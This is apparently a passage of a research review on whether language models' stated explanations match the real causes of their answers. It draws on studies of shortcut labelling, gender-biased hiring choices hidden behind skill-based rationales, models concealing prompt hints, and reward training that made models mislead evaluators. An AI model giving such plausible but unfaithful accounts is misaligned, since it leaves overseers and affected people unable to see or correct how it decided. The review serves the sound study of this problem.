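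A model can also find the right label in a way that none of the explanations describe. In this dataset, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, while "outdoors" and "animal" appear mostly in entailments. A model given only the second sentence of each pair can get 67% of the labels right. A model might therefore choose "contradiction" because of the word "nobody" and then write a sensible explanation comparing the two sentences.

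The training that Camburu and colleagues used would not have discouraged this. In one of their designs, a network chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. The training score measured how well the network predicted the correct label and the words of the human explanation. It didn't depend on whether the explanation matched how the network had reached its label. The network labelled 84% of pairs correctly. When the researchers checked its first 100 test answers by hand, 80 labels were right, but only about 35% of the explanations for those 80 were correct.

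They also found that a network shown only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right but fewer than 7 of 100 explanations. They took this as a sign that shortcuts are much less useful for writing correct explanations than for choosing labels. They are right, but this offers little protection against unfaithful explanations when a network can see both sentences, because it can use a shortcut to choose the label and still read the first sentence to write the explanation.

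In another design, one network wrote the explanation first, and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone. This guarantees that the label depends on the explanation. Accuracy fell slightly, to about 82%, but in the best version 64% of the explanations were correct. Even so, the first network may have picked a label by a shortcut and written an explanation to match, just as the director's bias shaped her interview notes. A network that read only the human explanations could identify the label 97% of the time, so the wording usually reveals the label.

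### Are human explanations a valid standard?

In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) objected to the assumption that explanations like these show the correct reasoning behind a label. People can often predict things they can't explain. Most drivers know that turning the key will start the car, but few could say in detail why. Similarly, a worker may know the right label for a pair of sentences but be unable to explain why it is right.

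Explanations are also incomplete, since nobody writes down every logical step. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence says that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the second says that men are attending a festival. The worker explained that the men are attending the festival, which only repeats the conclusion. Other explanations are wrong. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of about 10% overall and 20% for entailments. The errors were partly due to workers having an incentive to write as little as possible.

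Tan also cites Nisbett and Wilson, and adds that an admissions officer might use an applicant's legitimate achievements to justify a preference that was really about race. This problem is serious for datasets in which people explain their own judgements, but less so for e-SNLI, because workers can explain why one sentence contradicts another without observing their own minds. Tan similarly distinguishes reporting a mental process from following agreed rules.

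According to Tan, an incomplete human explanation may still teach a model something about the task if researchers know what kind of explanation they have collected. Some explanations point to evidence, some describe a mechanism, and some give a procedure. A model that learns from all three may produce text that resembles an explanation without describing any mechanism.

Better data would resolve most of Tan's objections, but it would not make human explanations a standard for faithfulness. Even if every worker described her own reasoning completely and accurately, a model that chose its labels by spotting the word "nobody" would misdescribe how it chose them if it repeated a worker's explanation.

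### Do models that imitate people explain themselves less faithfully?

If copying human explanations were a major source of unfaithfulness, models that imitate them closely should give less faithful explanations than models that don't. Siegel and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind across 75 models. Thirty-four were *pretrained* models, which only continue text. The researchers showed them ten solved examples with human explanations, and the models continued in the same style. The other 41 were *instruction-tuned* models, which developers had trained further to follow users' requests. These models can explain an answer without examples.

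The researchers tested the models on e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions, ECQA and ComVE. The models chose between five answers in ECQA and said which of two sentences went against common sense in ComVE. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, kept the 5% of insertions that sounded most natural, and used each one in a counterfactual test.

In one example, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the question is whether the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, explaining that he might be sweeping inside. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and did not mention "greyish". The explanation sounds like something a person would say, but it doesn't account for the changed answer, because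 the man was sweeping in the first version too.

The researchers scored a model over many such cases with the phi coefficient, the correlation between influence and mention from the earlier loan application example. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer. The model mentions 12 of those 20, and 16 of the 80 that don't change it.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
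| Changed the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Did not change it | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The correlation is

(12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) ≈ 0.36.

The terser model in the loan example scored about 0.6 because it made only 4 irrelevant mentions instead of 16. This measure needs only the model's text, unlike the one based on total shifts in probability, so researchers can use it on models whose probabilities are not public. The two measures mostly agree, with the text-only measure accounting for 92% of the variation in the other.

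On ECQA, the instruction-tuned models' explanations scored as more faithful than the explanations that imitated people, but on e-SNLI they scored as less faithful.

### Short explanations and complete ones

Length may explain much of this pattern. The human explanations for e-SNLI and ComVE were shorter than what instruction-tuned models usually write, and those for ECQA were longer. Pretrained models closely matched the length of their examples, so they mentioned fewer of the inserted words on e-SNLI and ComVE and more on ECQA, whether or not those words mattered. Instruction-tuned models' explanations also became shorter or longer in the same direction when the models were given human examples.

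A longer explanation is more likely to include both the word that changed the answer and words that had no effect. Short explanations tend to get a higher correlation, because most inserted words have no effect. On ComVE, only 1.4% of inserted words changed one large Qwen model's answer. If a model mentions 60% of the words that change its answer and 20% of those that don't, as in the example above, its correlation is 0.36 when a fifth of the words change the answer, but about 0.12 when only 1.4% do.

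Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure that does not depend on how many words are influential. They asked each instruction-tuned model for explanations at several levels of detail, from very concise to comprehensive. For each level, they plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned, and they measured the area under the resulting line. A model that mentions words regardless of their influence scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. A model that mentioned 60% of the influential words and 20% of the irrelevant ones at every level of detail would score 0.7, however rare the influential words were.

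On this view, asking a model to be brief or thorough mostly trades one kind of error for the other. A short explanation is easier to read and includes fewer irrelevant factors, but it leaves out more of the real ones. Instruction tuning lets users choose between the two, but it did not clearly improve the trade-off. Larger models did improve it, since they could mention more of the factors that mattered without mentioning more irrelevant ones.

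The lack of a consistent winner counts against the idea that imitating people does great harm on tasks like these. But the study is not a clean test of inheritance, because both groups of models had learned from people. Even the instruction-tuned models learned from huge amounts of human text before their extra training. The scoring is also crude because it looks only for the inserted word. It misses synonyms, and if the word were "colour", it would count "the colour of the building is irrelevant" as a mention.

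### Why larger models do better

Within each model family, larger models were more faithful on every measure that Siegel and colleagues used. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend with a different test. Its researchers asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. If the answer changes, the model has identified something that its answer depended on. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Their edits also overlapped more with the reasons that people gave, so explanations can become more faithful and more human-like at the same time.

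The trend may not hold for every kind of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues cite research by Tamera Lanham and colleagues in which reasoning became less faithful as models got larger. But Lanham's tests measured whether answers depended on the written reasoning, not whether the reasoning mentioned the factors that influenced the answer. A larger model may rely less on its written steps and still describe its decisions better.

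Larger models may also score well on faithfulness without having any access to how they decided. Siegel and colleagues point out that if a task has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, because it gives the most right answers. If the model has also learned to write explanations that people find convincing, it will describe that same solution. The explanation will be faithful, but only because the method that sounds most human is also the best one.

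In that case, a high score on common-sense questions is little evidence of how the model would explain a decision made in some other way. Addition is different because there are several good ways to add two numbers. On this sum, Claude's method was as accurate as the standard method of carrying, so the model could get the right answer whether or not its explanation matched its method.

### Are the explanations only generic?

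*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a given model would answer a slightly changed question. The predictors did better when they read the model's own explanation of its original answer than when they read one by a different model. This held in all five model families in the study. If models merely repeated the reasons that people usually give, it should not matter much which model wrote the explanation.

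In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job, but they gave different reasons. When the researchers raised her level of education and her years at the company, the two models disagreed about whether she would leave. All five predictors got the model's answer right when they had its own explanation, and wrong when they had the other model's.

This is good evidence that explanations contain information about the particular model, even if the wording comes from people, but it is weaker evidence of privileged access. The observers in Morris and colleagues' experiment had studied 100 choices by the person they were describing, while the other model here had only explained its own answer to the same question. A model that had studied the first model's past answers might have written an equally useful explanation.

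### How strong is the case for inheritance?

None of these studies shows that models copy human confabulations. To show this, researchers would have to know that the people who wrote the training text had misreported their reasons, and they rarely know that about ordinary text. Barez and colleagues compare chains of thought with the confabulations of split-brain patients, but only as an analogy, and they warn against assuming that models think like people.

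There is stronger evidence that models copy human explanations that don't fit what they did. People often mention carrying the 1 or reading a poem aloud when they explain their work, but neither matches what the model did. These are single examples from models released in 2024, so they don't show how often this happens.

Barez and colleagues also suggest that explanations may be unfaithful because a model processes information along many paths at once, while an explanation has to be one sequence of sentences. It will therefore leave out most of the paths, whatever text the model was trained on. This probably explains many omissions. It does less to explain why Claude described carrying digits, since a summary of its two paths could have mentioned the estimate or the last digit. Claude instead gave the schoolbook method, which suggests that the content came from human text even if the model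 had no way to report its real method.

An experiment could separate these causes by changing the explanations while keeping the task the same. Researchers could train three small models on the same sums and answers. The first would also be trained on explanations that use carrying, and the second on equally long explanations that use rounding, in which 36 + 59 becomes 36 + 60 − 1. The third would be trained on explanations of other subjects but none of addition. The researchers would then look inside all three models to check that they added in the same way, because training on explanations of a method might lead a model to use it.

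If the first two models added in the same way but described carrying and rounding respectively, they would have inherited their explanations from the text. If the model given no addition lessons left out just as much of its method, the omissions would have some other cause. As a further control, a different model could describe the same computations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) makes a similar comparison to test whether models have privileged access to their internal workings. A model that only repeats what it has read should describe its own computations no better than the other model does.

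To test whether models inherit confabulation, researchers would need human explanations that they know to be false. They could run a large survey like the stockings one, with a position effect strong enough to sway most people, and train one model on the shoppers' choices and stated reasons. They could train a second model on the same choices, with the reasons corrected to say that the shopper chose the pair because it was last. If both models favoured the last option but only the first model cited the knit, that model would have learned the bias from the shoppers' choices and the confabulation from their explanations.

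## When does making an explanation more human-like make it less faithful?

Making an explanation human-like conflicts with keeping it faithful when people would find the real cause strange or unacceptable, when a short explanation leaves out something the reader needs, or when training rewards explanations because people like them. But if a model ranks job applicants by experience, an explanation that gives this reason in the words a manager would use is both human-like and faithful.

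### Strange or unacceptable causes

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. Across 100 attempts, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits or skills in 85% of cases and their ages in 62%, but never their sex.

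The researchers then made A the woman and B the man, and changed nothing else. If the model had based its choice on age, skills and traits, it would still have preferred B. Instead it chose A 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned sex.

Averaging the two versions separates the effect of sex from that of everything else. The woman won (74 + 70) / 2 = 72% of the time. Candidate B, who was a woman in one version and a man in the other, won (74 + 30) / 2 = 52% of the time. The two descriptions were almost evenly matched, so the choices depended much more on sex than on the rest of the description.

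Here is one of the model's explanations, in paraphrase, beside one that would have been faithful:

| Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|
| "B is better qualified, because nursing involves solving problems and only B's description mentions that skill." | "I chose B mainly because she is a woman. Taken together, the candidates' ages and skills hardly favoured either of them. If B had been the man, I would probably have chosen A." |

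After the swap, one explanation was that A's age and experience might give her an advantage. The model seems to have counted whatever attributes the woman had in her favor, much as people redefined the criteria for a police chief to suit the man.

The faithful explanation is as easy to read as the plausible one, but no employer could use it to justify hiring anyone. The employer still needs it more, because the plausible one makes a biased process look fair.

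*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a similar case with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-3.5. In the scenario, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

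Most misleading explanations don't seem to come from hidden bias, though. The same researchers looked for explanations that led all five predictor models to mispredict how the explaining model would answer a slightly different question. About 6% to 9% of explanations from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models had this effect. When the task was to predict a person's income, these failures were about 1.4 times as common if the two questions differed in the person's education as if they did not. For sex, race and age, the ratio was about 1. The researchers concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and were not concealing prejudice.

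That reading is reasonable, but a ratio of 1 for sex could also mean that sex rarely affected these predictions, so there was little to conceal. Sex did affect the predictions in the nursing and driving examples.

Models' explanations also leave out causes that nobody would be embarrassed to admit. Matton and colleagues scored faithfulness by the correlation between how much each fact in a question influenced a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited that fact. On questions designed to bring out social bias, they found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all left out the influence of safety measures. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, had the highest faithfulness score.

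Other causes are odd. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's output. The explanation "I said yes because of the comma" might be faithful, but it would convince few people that the answer was right. But an odd cause is easier to disclose than a prejudice. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59, for example, was unfamiliar, yet a reader can understand it from a two-sentence description and has no reason to object to it.

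### Choosing one cause among several

People rarely want a complete list of causes. Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research on human explanation describes explanations as selective, because people pick out a few causes, and contrastive, because they usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), give the example of Elmo, who drank some water. "He was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. "He hates tea" explains only why he didn't drink tea. The speaker usually leaves the alternative unstated and relies on the listener to assume the same one.

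An explanation that gives a single real cause can be harmless or misleading. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who earn at least £30,000 and have missed no payments in the past year. Ana and Ben both earn £25,000. Ana has always paid on time, but Ben has missed two payments. The model rejects both with the same explanation: "Your income is below £30,000."

Ana and Ben will both conclude that they would have got the loan with a higher salary. Ana will be right, but if Ben finds a better-paid job and applies again, the model will reject him for his missed payments. The sentence he read was true, but it led him to a false belief about how the model decides.

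Now suppose the model's salary threshold is only £20,000 for people in one wealthy district. Ana's explanation is still true, and a higher salary would still get her the loan. But she may want to know why her cousin, who lives in that district and earns the same salary, was approved. They got different results because of their addresses, which the explanation leaves out.

A selected cause is therefore enough when it accounts for the difference the reader has in mind and nothing else would have produced the same decision. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses a similar idea to test explanations. A person reads a model's answer and explanation, then infers what the model would do with other inputs. The explanation is *precise* if those inferences match what the model does, and *general* if it also shows how the model handles inputs the reader hasn't seen. Ben's explanation is imprecise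 because it leads him to expect a loan he won't get.

Adding the clause "and your missed payments would have ruled you out anyway" would fix it. Adding causes indiscriminately would not help, since Siegel and colleagues found that wordier explanations also mention more factors that made no difference. A short explanation can still give the right cause, but the model has to choose that cause with the reader's question in mind. If the question is unclear, the model can ask the reader what they want explained.

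### Rewarding explanations that people like

Developers often train models on people's preferences using a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model receives only the text of an answer. It can't distinguish a description of how the model decided from a good story composed to fit. Human raters have the same difficulty, so training may favour the story if it is more appealing.

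Some evidence suggests that an explanation is more appealing when it leaves out something that influenced the answer. For *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, James Chua and Owain Evans had GPT-4o compare responses that reached the same answer, only one of which admitted that a cue in the prompt had played a part. GPT-4o preferred the response without the admission in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on which model had written it. Admissions can read badly, as when one model wrote that it was "a bit confused" because its analysis pointed to A but the format pointed to C.

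Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, ran the most direct test of what such preferences do in training. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, two kinds of task. In one, it had to solve an algebra problem without consulting solutions in the prompt, which included the solution to that problem. In the other, it had to fill a gap in a sentence with "his" or "her" without relying on stereotypes about a profession mentioned in it.

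In a counterfactual test, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They counted a response as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present, and did not acknowledge using it.

For the training, the model wrote ten responses to each prompt and a reward model ranked them. The researchers then trained the model to favour the highest-ranked response over the lowest. They did this with two different reward models, and tested the results both on a single response to each question and on the majority answer from 16 responses. The percentages of unfaithful explanations were:

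| Task | Before training | After training with the smaller reward model | After training with the larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, single response | 24.8% | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| Algebra, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| Pronouns, single response | 13.7% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Pronouns, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 9.8% | 25.0% |

Unfaithful explanations became more common in six of the eight comparisons and less common in two, although one of the increases and one of the decreases were smaller than a percentage point. The choice of reward model mattered a great deal. On the pronoun task, one reward model made unfaithful explanations more common, while the other, if anything, made them less common.

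These percentages are shares of all responses, so they can rise either because the model is less candid about using the cue or because it uses the cue more often. Another experiment by Ferreira and colleagues shows both patterns. They did no further training and had the larger reward model pick the best of 16 responses. On the algebra task, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% while acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. On the pronoun task, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, but acknowledgments also rose, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

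The instructions also created much of the conflict. Ferreira and colleagues told the model not to use the cue, so an honest response had to admit breaking a rule, which the reward model penalised. Training may do less harm when the real cause is something a rater wouldn't mind. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), another small case study, reports that after learning from examples, the Olmo 3 model concealed a hint in 43% of the answers that followed it. This rose to 57% after preference training, then fell to 51% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

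*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers indirect support. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) means training on people's ratings. With an imperfect reward, a model learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model became more accurate, but on a question-answering task its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. However, the study measured correctness rather than faithfulness, and a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation.

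The direct evidence that rewarding convincing explanations makes them less faithful is thin because it comes from a few small models, and the raters in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments were programs rather than people. Research on whether training for faithfulness makes explanations less convincing has a similar gap. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, for example, did not measure whether people found the trained model's explanations plausible or preferred them to the original model's.

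### Do convincing explanations mislead readers?

Training might favour unfaithful explanations, but this would matter less if readers could spot them. Several studies have tested a similar ability by giving people explanations of wrong answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited people who had finished high school and showed them questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Most participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different kinds of explanation:

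| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, chains of thought made people much more willing to accept correct answers and no more willing to accept wrong ones. Post hoc arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but each figure comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. People who saw any kind of explanation judged the answers more accurately overall than people who saw none. These results are less alarming than the paper's summary, which says that chains of thought and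 post hoc explanations made people accept answers regardless of whether they were correct.

More worryingly, participants said 83% of the time that the post hoc argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the post hoc arguments after seeing DeepSeek-R1's answers, without access to how R1 had reached them. Nobody measured how faithful R1's chains of thought were, but R1 had at least written them before answering. A developer who chose explanations by asking users which ones made the AI's reasoning clear would have chosen the post hoc arguments.

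Explanations can also sway people on questions they might expect to judge for themselves. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions. AI-written arguments for or against an answer shifted the ratings, and could make people more accepting of implausible answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite other studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even though the answers were wrong.

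Explanations that were unfaithful by design did not increase reliance on the AI in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023). In the study, 80 people judged whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers. The AI did not exist, and the researchers generated its predictions from the participants' own choices, so that half were right and many disagreed with those choices.

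Half the participants also saw explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. According to one explanation, a song would win because the line suggested determination and the singer's delivery was emotive. The participants had learned that the AI's only inputs were the artist, the country and the lyrics, so it had no information about her delivery. None of them pointed out errors of this kind.

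Of the 40 people who saw these explanations, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. The difference was not statistically significant. The group with explanations was also more doubtful that the AI could predict the next winner. Yet it reported slightly more trust in the AI on a questionnaire, though only 31 people across both groups completed it.

This result doesn't show that people can resist bogus explanations. Participants in both groups switched answers only about 8% of the times the AI disagreed with them, so there was little reliance for an explanation to change. They had already committed to an answer and had heard part of each song. People in Palod's experiment mostly could not solve the problems and had no first answer to defend. Explanations may be more persuasive when readers have no prior opinion, but the two studies differ in too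 many ways to establish this.

### Is the conflict avoidable?

The faithful explanation of the nursing decision is short, selective and contrastive. It gives one main cause and describes what would have happened if the candidates' sexes had been different. It has the form of an explanation a person might give, and only its content would make an employer uncomfortable.

Ordinary language can also carry accurate information about a model, as the predictions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* showed. The researchers measured how much a model's explanations helped the predictors, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

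(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score would be 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The explanations, which the models wrote in everyday language, were useful but far from complete.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using language models to translate technical findings about a decision into terms non-experts can follow. They warn that the translation can distort a faithful account by leaving out causes or inventing them, so they recommend checking it against the original. An explanation can be put in simpler words without making either error.

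Jacovi and Goldberg's 2021 article gives the best account of what such a check should cover. They studied systems with two parts, one that highlights words in a text and a second that makes a decision from those words alone. Researchers had regarded these highlights as faithful because the second part provably received no other input.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a system classifying a film review. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the highlighting part has learned a strong association between the word "Iran" and negative reviews. It has also learned from human explanations, which avoid giving reasons like that. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". The deciding part receives only that word and outputs "negative". The highlight correctly shows what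 the deciding part used, but a reader will think the system judged the review by the word "disappointed".

Highlights can also carry information that readers would never look for. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a program to guess, from only the positions of the highlights, how three real systems had classified news stories. The program was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the systems used the positions as a code, but the usual definition of faithfulness wouldn't have ruled it out.

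They conclude that an explanation must meet two conditions. It must accurately describe the causes of the decision, and the model must behave as people will naturally take the explanation to imply. Ben's loan explanation meets only the first. His income was too low, but he took the explanation to mean that a higher income would be enough.

To meet both conditions, they propose reversing the order. The system first decides from the whole text, then highlights some words and checks that it would make the same decision from those words alone. It can also choose words that favour its answer over a particular alternative, such as "business" over "technology" for a news story. A reader can then treat the highlighted words as evidence for the decision.

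The proposal succeeds partly because it claims less. In the film example, "disappointed" would probably pass the check, because the word alone suggests a negative review. But the system could have based its decision on "Iran" without highlighting that word. A reader who understands that the highlight is supporting evidence won't be misled, but still won't learn the main cause of the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that plausibility is the wrong goal. A person may give an explanation to persuade, but whoever asked for it usually wants to understand the decision, and can then judge whether the reasons were good. By that standard, "mainly because she is a woman" is an excellent explanation because it shows the employer what is wrong with the decision, even though it does little to justify it.

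### Models that do well on both

If human-like explanations had to be less faithful, models that scored higher on one measure should score lower on the other. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, compared six small models on two sets of medical questions and found no such pattern. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for plausibility (P) and another for faithfulness (F), which the researchers combined as

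2PF / (P + F),

so that a model could not make up for unfaithful explanations by being very plausible.

On QPain, a set of cases about pain management, Llama 3 scored 0.76 for plausibility and 0.58 for faithfulness, for a combined score of 0.66. Google's Gemma was slightly more plausible, at 0.79, but scored only 0.23 for faithfulness, for a combined score of 0.36. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Gemma scored highest on both measures, with 0.74 for plausibility and 0.65 for faithfulness. Across the six models, the correlation between plausibility and faithfulness was about 0.8 on PubMedQA and 0.4 on QPain. Six models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but neither correlation suggests a trade-off.

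The measures are also rough. No humans rated the explanations, and plausibility mostly meant resemblance to an expert's explanation and consistency between attempts. One of the faithfulness tests rewrote an explanation to support the opposite answer and checked whether the model changed its answer. This measures whether a model's answer responds to an explanation, not whether the explanation named the real causes of the original answer. A more capable model might do well on all the tests just because it follows text better.

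*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) offers evidence on the reverse question, whether making explanations more faithful makes them less plausible. Its researchers trained models to give explanations more consistent with the parts of the input that had influenced their answers. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations for plausibility, giving the original models an average of 2.92 out of 3 and the trained models 2.88. This was a quick check, and the questions covered common sense and school science, where the real reasons for an answer are seldom embarrassing. On such questions, making explanations more faithful need not make them noticeably less plausible.

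### When the goals diverge and when they agree

If GPT-3.5 had chosen the nurse for her problem-solving skills, its explanation would have been both convincing and accurate. An explanation can be both human-like and faithful when the model decides for reasons that people would recognise and accept, and the explanation gives the one that answers the reader's question. Many ordinary decisions may be like this.

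Making an explanation more human-like can make it less faithful when disclosing the real cause would lower people's opinion of the answer. A model that behaves as if it wants a high rating then does better by citing something else. Expert raters would help only in part. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical language may convince a lay reader even when a doctor can see that the reasoning is flawed. But when the medical reasoning is sound, the doctor can't tell from the text whether the model actually used it.

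Much may also depend on what raters are asked to do. An experiment could show people a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same decision, and vary whether the real cause is ordinary, odd or discriminatory. Half the raters would choose the explanation they found more convincing. The other half would choose the one they wanted to use to predict the model's next few decisions, and would be paid for correct predictions. If the second group learned from its mistakes and came to prefer faithful explanations such as "because she is a woman", the conflict between human-likeness and faithfulness would come more from what developers ask people to rate than from people's taste in explanations.

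## Can AI models be taught to report their reasons accurately?

AI models can learn to report some of their reasons more accurately, at least on tasks similar to those they were trained on. Unlike psychologists studying people, AI researchers can install a cause in a model, check that it affects the model's decisions, rerun those decisions as often as they like, and then train the model on accurate reports.

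### Installing a set of preferences

Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each choice differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100 that set how much the character cared about it. The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

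A negative weight meant that the character preferred less of something. For example, Macbeth might want a small flat with high ceilings. The random weights produced many unusual preferences like this, which a model could not guess from what people usually want.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers gave them 50 new choices per character and fitted weights to their answers. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. They also asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute when choosing for a given character. They asked this in new conversations that contained none of the model's choices, so it could not work out the weights from them.

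These are the correlations between the weights that the models reported and the weights that guided the choices:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which had not seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

If training had left some of a model's common-sense preferences in place, the model could have reported its weights partly correctly by relying on common sense. To test this, the researchers asked the original models to report weights for the same characters and compared their answers with the weights the trained models were using. The two were almost unrelated, so the trained models' accuracy must have come from what they learned from the choices.

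For the further training, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in GPT-4o's weights, and a correlation of 0.74 accounts for about 55%. The trained models came close to the correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. However, those people were describing their own preferences without training, while the models were imitating characters and had been trained on correct answers.

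The improvement also carried over to preferences the researchers had not installed. They introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals, and let the models rely on their own ideas of what each would like. Training on reports about the old characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, because experimenters did not install most of what people want to know about a model. But the control does not cover this result, and other models might have guessed these weights fairly well because they may have similar ideas about what the new characters would like.

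Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose high ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught a model to say that Macbeth cares about ceilings. If so, it could give the right answer without consulting the process it uses to choose. A critical paper, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), raises the related problem that an outsider can also estimate how much weight a model gives each attribute by sampling its choices, since that is how researchers measure those weights.

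Both models learned from the same choices, which allows a simple check. If GPT-4o's reports fitted GPT-4o-mini's weights as well as they fitted its own, the reports would reflect what the models learned from those choices and would not be evidence of privileged access.

### Rewarding faithful explanations

Users usually want a reason in words, and other researchers have trained models to give one. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers added to each question either a random word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

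The researchers tried two kinds of training. In the first, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, but when they explained a decision, they often wrote that the inserted word had not affected it. In the second, the models wrote explanations and earned a reward whenever they mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision or left out one that had not. Half of the insertions had changed the decision, so a model that always mentioned them, or never did, would have earned the reward only half the time.

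Rewarding the models' explanations worked much better. The phi coefficient between an insertion's influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen when the insertions were random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 when they were opinions. The opinion scores deserve some caution because the paper gives the same pair of figures for the yes-or-no training, which may be a copying error.

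The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. On question sets left out of the training, the best score was 0.69. When Llama was trained only on random words, it scored 0.18 on opinions. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

The training also made explanations shorter, especially when the model treated an insertion as unimportant. Shorter explanations avoid false mentions but could leave out context that a reader needs. The models did not cheat by copying more of the question to be sure of including the right word. A harder problem is that the researchers worked out which insertions mattered before training began. As training changed a model, an insertion that had once flipped its answer might no longer do so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from changes in how the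 models decided, and the researchers did not measure the size of those changes.

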